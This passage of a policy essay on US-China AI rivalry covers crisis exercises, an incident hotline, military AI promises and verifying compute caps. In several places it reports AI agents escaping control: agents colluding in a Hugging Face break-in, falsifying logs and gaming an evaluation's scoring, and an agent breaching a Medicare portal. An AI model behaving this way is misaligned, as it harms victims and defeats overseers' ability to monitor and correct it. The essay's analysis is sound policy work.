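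Some smaller steps are possible now. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This matters even if the companies are independent of the government, because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. The Defense Department could let more members of Congress see its most secret AI weapons programmes.

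Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, though earlier attempts to reform its war powers failed. The wording would matter. For example, one bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to a one-hour attack by machines. Secret operations need separate rules, because a president can now limit some reports about them to eight congressional leaders.

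None of these smaller steps would reassure a rival that was convinced the United States could and would dominate it. They are more useful while the rival is undecided, which is a good reason to take them early. They would also do little good if American leaders kept talking about military superiority.

### Finding out in time

A government has to understand AI before it can judge a rival's progress. According to *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, only a handful of people in the American government understood what was happening in 2025. That is the group's impression, not a count, but the officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also described an uneven understanding. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Letting officials use AI systems in their own work is an inexpensive remedy that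 can start at once.

Governments also need information that companies don't publish. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access to internal data. A law could require developers to report how quickly their unreleased models are improving, and to report serious incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Reporting would mean extra work for companies, and a government office that held all their secrets would attract spies. The office could reduce that danger by collecting only measurements and leaving the models and research methods with the companies.

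RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends that governments treat incident reports, registers of large computers and inspections of AI facilities as part of national security. A state needs to know what its own industry is doing to show a rival that it is complying with an agreement. Monitoring is also useful without an agreement, because a government that knows how fast AI is improving at home can compare that with reports from abroad.

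The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought lawmakers and experts together in January to look for "no regrets" steps, which are worth taking whether or not AGI comes soon. Participants broadly agreed that the risks will grow as systems become more capable, so governments should not wait for a single milestone. Monitoring therefore has to track several abilities, such as hacking and automated research.

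Spying on rivals takes longer to set up. Mazarr expects intelligence about AI to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. Satellites can find new data centres, but an agency may need years to recruit someone who knows what happens inside them. If the rival discovers the spying, it may suspect sabotage.

Armed forces need forecasts as well as spies because their equipment lasts for decades. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then be obsolete before its first deployment.

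### Rehearsing a crisis

Exercises can show which questions leaders will ask while there is still time to find the answers. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of its "Day After AGI" simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players debated how American security could suffer if China reached AGI before an American company did. They often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and access to private or even classified data for American AI companies. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would give China a lasting advantage. Players' views on whether the advantage would last affected how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American AI but make war more likely.

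In Robot Insurgency, another scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series, AI agents that had escaped control launched a global cyberattack. Players had to explain what the attack meant for American security and recommend a response. Finding out who or what was responsible was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded.

These exercises are weak evidence of how a real president would behave, since the players' decisions can't start a real war. They are better at showing what information leaders would lack. If players ask whether a Chinese lead would last, for example, an agency can start studying that question now. Officials should also include reassurance among the options, since leaders who were offered only sabotage and a crash programme would learn to choose between those two.

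### When a rival's AI seems to be improving itself

Suppose a usually reliable source inside a Chinese AI company tells an American intelligence agency that the company's newest system now does most of its research without people, and that progress has become several times faster.

An unprepared government has no earlier estimate to compare the report with. Officials call American AI companies, which may gain from an alarming answer. By Tuesday, three agencies have repeated the report, so it looks like three separate pieces of evidence. On Wednesday, the president's advisers discuss a crash programme and a cyberattack, because those are the options they have heard of. When the story leaks, the president promises to do whatever it takes to win. Leaders in Beijing, who may know that the report is false, take this as a threat.

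A prepared government starts with an estimate, say a 10% chance that a Chinese company has reached this point. If such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 25%. The government might then learn that the company has suddenly taken computers away from paying customers. If that evidence is independent of the report and four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 57%. Another agency repeating the same source would not raise the estimate.

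The prepared government also knows roughly how long it has before China catches up. If China is about 28 weeks behind and its pace of progress doubles while the American pace stays the same, it catches up in 28 weeks. At ten times its old pace, it catches up in about three weeks. Reports from American companies help officials judge which pace is plausible, since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, even with better access to chips than Chinese companies have.

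On Monday, the government therefore takes only steps that would do little harm if the report were wrong. AI companies tighten security and move copies of their models to other sites. Power companies and banks repair known flaws in their software. Intelligence agencies look for independent evidence, and analysts assess whether a Chinese lead would last. The armed forces leave their nuclear alert level unchanged, because raising it could look like preparation for an attack.

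On Tuesday, American officials privately ask Beijing whether people still control the company's most advanced systems, keeping the question general to protect the source. They also say the United States is not preparing an attack. They tell allies how uncertain the evidence is. If the story leaks, the president says the government is checking it and has plans whether or not it is true.

If Chinese progress really is ten times faster, the company will make ten weeks of progress at the old rate during a week of checking. But if the report has a 25% chance of being true, a government that attacked on Monday would be three times as likely to be acting on a false report as on a true one.

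## What could rivals agree on, and how could they check it?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for private calls about runaway AI projects. A question to Beijing is more useful if someone there expects the call and has permission to answer. The agreement is the most practical result so far of on-and-off talks that began in 2024.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

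American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and there was no second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again in the spring of 2026, amid alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. When Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House did not formally announce the dialogue at first, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

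Negotiators met again in New York on 20 September. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI and placed them within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks too.

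Both governments announced the results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, Mint reported, but did not adopt it.

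According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, and neither government appears to have published a result.

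Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting includes this, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the account mentions no limits on military systems. So far, the only evidence of the military promise is therefore one American official's description of the conversation.

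### How would an incident channel work?

A company has to warn its own government before that government can warn its rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's threshold is a threat to national security.

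The channel also needs people to respond to alerts. By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This may be because neither has an obvious candidate for the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies, as well as the armed forces, have a stake in the subject.

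Technical staff could handle most calls. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. The staff would therefore need authority to alert their superiors without first agreeing on what had happened.

A useful warning would include which systems the agents had entered, when they got in and whether the company had stopped them. It need not include the model or how the company trained it. Deciding whether to reveal the software flaw the agents used is harder. The victim needs to know about the flaw to make repairs, but the victim's own hackers could use it elsewhere.

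A call reassures the other side more if it arrives before they notice the intrusion. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese network, and China would put the chance that Washington ordered it at 20%. Suppose also that Washington would call before China noticed in 90% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, because a warning would usually spoil the attack. An early call would then cut China's suspicion from 20% to about 1%.

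If Washington did not call, Beijing's suspicion of an attack would rise to about 70%. Once a channel exists, silence looks like evidence of an attack, which is dangerous if Washington is silent only because the company has not told it anything. If Beijing knew that Washington would give early warning of only 30% of accidents, silence would raise its suspicion to just 25%. Each government should therefore tell the other how little it may know.

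### The escaped agents as test cases

The incidents of 2026 show how much warnings between governments depend on domestic reporting. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between governments could have shortened that delay only if the American government already knew about the breach.

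METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other in the July Hugging Face break-in, and that about 700 had joined the attack. VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company's first account of such an incident could therefore be honest but wrong, so the channel has to allow corrections.

The three thresholds would give different answers for incidents like these.

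| Threshold | Break-in at Hugging Face | Breach of a Chinese health data portal | Accidental attack that closes a Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Notify | Notify | Notify |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | Notify |
| Threat to national security | Unclear | Unclear | Probably notify |

Triolo's threshold seems the best one for technical staff because they can apply it within hours. The harm may take days to measure, and METR did not publish its conclusion about the agents' motive until August. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which someone watching the attack from outside could hardly have guessed.

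The drawback is that staff might exchange so many warnings that they treat a serious one as routine. Google, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their agents hacked other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua. If there were 200 such cases a year, the staff would exchange about four warnings a week. Leaders would need a higher threshold, such as Chan's.

Open-weight models leave a gap in incident reporting that no threshold can close. If criminals in a third country ran a Chinese model on rented computers and the model attacked an American bank, there would be no company to report the incident, and Beijing might know nothing about it. Washington would have to ask Beijing about the attack instead of waiting to be told. Incident reporting would also miss deliberate attacks by governments, because no government would report its own.

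### Keeping the line open

Chinese officials have sometimes been hard to reach in a crisis. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Regular meetings have done somewhat better. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, US and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and now take place twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

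In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use this agreement as a model for AI and conclude that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks only partly support this conclusion, because they stopped for 20 months when tension over Taiwan was high. An AI channel that closed the same way would be unavailable when governments most needed it, so they should agree beforehand to keep it open during other disputes.

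The two armed forces are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Which agreements would be hardest?

An incident channel requires little from either side. Agreements that would do more to slow or limit AI require more from both and are harder to check.

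| Agreement | Position in early December 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The two governments use different names for AI itself | Vague terms make later promises vague |
| Notice of incidents | Both accept the principle | Companies have to report quickly |
| Human control of nuclear use | Biden and Xi agreed on it in 2024 | Outsiders cannot inspect command systems |
| Limits on other military uses | Bessent describes an oral understanding | "Human involvement" can mean very little |
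| Caps on training | Only researchers' proposals | Inspectors must count chips and see what they are doing |
| A halt | Trump opposes controls that would stifle AI | Both states give up large expected gains |

Vocabulary is the easiest thing for rivals to agree on, but it still matters. The US and Chinese governments both say they want "strategic stability". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, pairs it with "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, The Korea Times reports. Xi uses it to describe the whole relationship, and the two sides have agreed to draw up an action plan for it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither use is close to the technical meaning, which concerns how tempted each side is to strike first.

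Chinese institutions have offered some terms for describing AI risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It distinguishes red lines, which no system should cross, from yellow lines, early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a Chinese standards committee, grades risks by a system's capability, its setting and how widely people use it.

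Definitions of this kind could help the people at each end of the channel. If an American described the Hugging Face break-in as a flaw in the reward and a Chinese official recorded it as a loss of control, only the Chinese official would think a red line had been crossed. But Beijing has not built a public programme on these ideas. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, China has set out no clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Americans to shape much of it.

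### Promises about nuclear weapons and other military uses

Leaders could promise human control over nuclear weapons fairly easily because they want to keep that power anyway. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration, whose text appears in The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026).

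Such a promise covers only the last step. In the earlier Taiwan example, a human leader makes the decision, but he bases it on one page that software has largely written. A stronger agreement would also cover warning and advice. For example, each state could promise to wait until two independent kinds of sensor had confirmed an alert before acting on it, or to tell its leaders which parts of a briefing came from AI.

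No state would let a rival inspect its command system to check these promises, and any state that did could change the software in a few minutes once the inspectors left. States would have to keep the promises out of self-interest, since each government is safer if its own warnings are reliable. A promise not to hack the other side's nuclear command system is slightly easier to check, because the victim may detect the intrusion, though it would not always know who was behind it.

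Bessent's account of the military understanding leaves the main terms open, including whether a commander has to approve each strike or only the campaign. If approving the campaign is enough, one signature on the first day of the war against Iran would have satisfied the promise, even if software had chosen all of the thousands of targets after that. Requiring approval for each strike would slow armed forces that want AI mostly for its speed.

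TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. After a missile strike, investigators could learn little from the wreckage, because it would look the same whether a person or a program picked the target. They would need the attacking army's records, which would also show how that army fights.

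The strongest states have resisted wider agreements. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At the February 2026 summit of REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. These texts may still shape what other states consider normal, but they cannot restrain countries that refuse to endorse them.

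### Why inspection is hard to accept

Arms control is uncommon even for weapons that inspectors can count. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspection has to show enough to catch cheating, but whatever it shows may also help the rival win a war.

Suppose inspectors must see 30% of a weapons programme to have a good chance of noticing a violation, but a rival that saw more than 20% could plan a successful attack on it. Then no amount of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even if both want an agreement. An agreement would become possible if a different method gave inspectors the same chance after seeing only 10%.

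Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein had ended most of his banned programmes, but he still obstructed UN inspectors, partly because he feared that the United States would use their findings to attack him. American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his government.

New START avoided much of this problem. Missile silos are large, and each side already knew where the other's were. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and an inspector who counted the warheads on one missile learned little that would help destroy it.

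AI inspectors often need to see the same things a spy would most like to steal. To confirm that a training run is harmless, an inspector might want to examine the code, the data and the finished model. An American company that withholds evidence from its public reports is very unlikely to show the underlying material to Chinese officials.

AI is also hard to inspect because it has two features described in Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Outsiders can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, so inspectors have to look closely. AI is deeply embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so looking closely exposes many other secrets.

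The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, partly at sites that also did civilian work. The treaty had no inspections. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to add some, arguing that they would miss cheating and endanger both defence and commercial secrets.

The AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose might make inspection easier. If its members kept military models in separate data centres, inspectors could examine the civilian models without learning much about the armed forces. But companies now sell similar models to military and civilian customers, and an army could copy a civilian model and retrain it in secret. The cartel would also have to persuade companies to give up the savings from building one model for everyone. The cartel seems more promising for the largest and most specialised systems than for AI in general.

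### Counting the chips

Compute is the best place to start because it is the part of a rival's AI that outsiders can see most easily. A compute accounting system would need several steps.

1. Chipmakers report how many AI chips they produce, and inspectors compare this with the supply of other parts, such as high-bandwidth memory.
2. Each chip gets a unique identity, and its owner registers where it is.
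3. Inspectors visit some of the registered sites, while satellites and electricity records help them look for unregistered ones.
4. Inspectors subtract the registered chips, and those that owners can prove they have destroyed, from the total. The remainder is unaccounted for.

Suppose a country has made or imported chips equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s. Its companies have registered 930,000 and can prove that they scrapped 30,000, so 40,000 are unaccounted for. These may be in a warehouse, with a smuggler or in a secret data centre.

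An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, the missing chips could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a secret data centre with 4% of the country's chips could exceed that limit in about 72 days.

A count of China's chips would have to be very accurate to rule this out. The Institute for Progress estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error would be 46,000. Current estimates are far less accurate than that. New chips would be easier to account for, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory, but the old ones would remain a problem until they wore out or became obsolete.

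Inspectors can also look for heavy electricity use. If the hidden site used as much power per chip as the one at Horinger, it would need about 84 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. But if the chips were split among 40 buildings, each building would need only about two megawatts, no more than many factories use. Training across many sites is possible, though slower and less efficient.

### Checking what the chips are doing

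An owner could also break the rules with a registered chip, so inspectors would need to know how it is being used. Hardware attestation lets a chip prove its identity and what software it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement of these facts. An inspector can check the signature without learning the key. Some recent chips can already do this for cloud customers who want to be sure their data is safe.

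In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check a training run. Chips would regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training, so the developer could not later give a false account of that model without a mismatch. Inspectors would pick parts of the run at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.

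If a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, checking 300 intervals would catch the falsification about 95% of the time. The trusted computer could report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors would never see the model. This would partly solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But a hidden chip produces no records to check, so attestation cannot replace counting chips.

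Much of this is not ready. Today's attestation was designed to protect customers from ordinary attackers, but under a treaty it would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that it could undermine Nvidia's attestation too. Repeating a training run also gives slightly different numbers each time, so inspectors would have to allow some margin, and a state could hide cheating within it.

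Rivals would also have to agree on whose hardware to trust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having installed. American inspectors would have similar doubts about a Huawei chip that reported its own compliance. A separate monitoring device that both countries had designed and tested might be more acceptable, but it would still have to be built.

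*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including built-in chip features, attached devices, and protection for whistleblowers. If each method missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. But a state that controlled the chips, the guards and the staff might defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues find that engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology.

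Governments could begin without a treaty. Each could choose one commercial data centre that does no secret work and let the other side's engineers try to fool the monitoring. Failures there would do little harm and would show which devices to improve.

### Caps and a halt

A cap on training compute would limit the size of the largest models, but it would become less strict as algorithms improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve after two years what would once have taken 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To remain equally strict, the cap would have to fall steadily, and faster if AI speeds up the research. It would also not cover improvements from giving a finished model more computing time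 per question.

MIRI published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, while the 40,000 missing chips would take about 17 hours. Fewer hidden chips are needed to break a lower cap, so the chip count has to be more accurate.

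In one respect, a complete halt would be easier to check than a cap. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the whole class, so finding a single missile would prove a violation. Under a ban on all large training runs, inspectors would likewise not need to measure a run's size. They would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use, because nobody proposes to switch off the AI services that a billion people rely on.

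A halt could also break down quickly, since the chips, the researchers and the existing models would remain. A state that restarted in secret would gain more the longer its rival took to notice. Monitoring would therefore need to detect a restart within weeks, and each side would need to know in advance how the other would respond.

A halt is politically the least likely of these agreements. It may be in states' own interest if the danger is large enough. The heads of the biggest American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. But Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to VOA. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says even a more modest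 arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A serious accident could change those views within days, but developing and testing a monitoring device would take years, as would compiling a reliable count of chips. Governments that start this work only after an accident would have to choose between an agreement they cannot check and no agreement.
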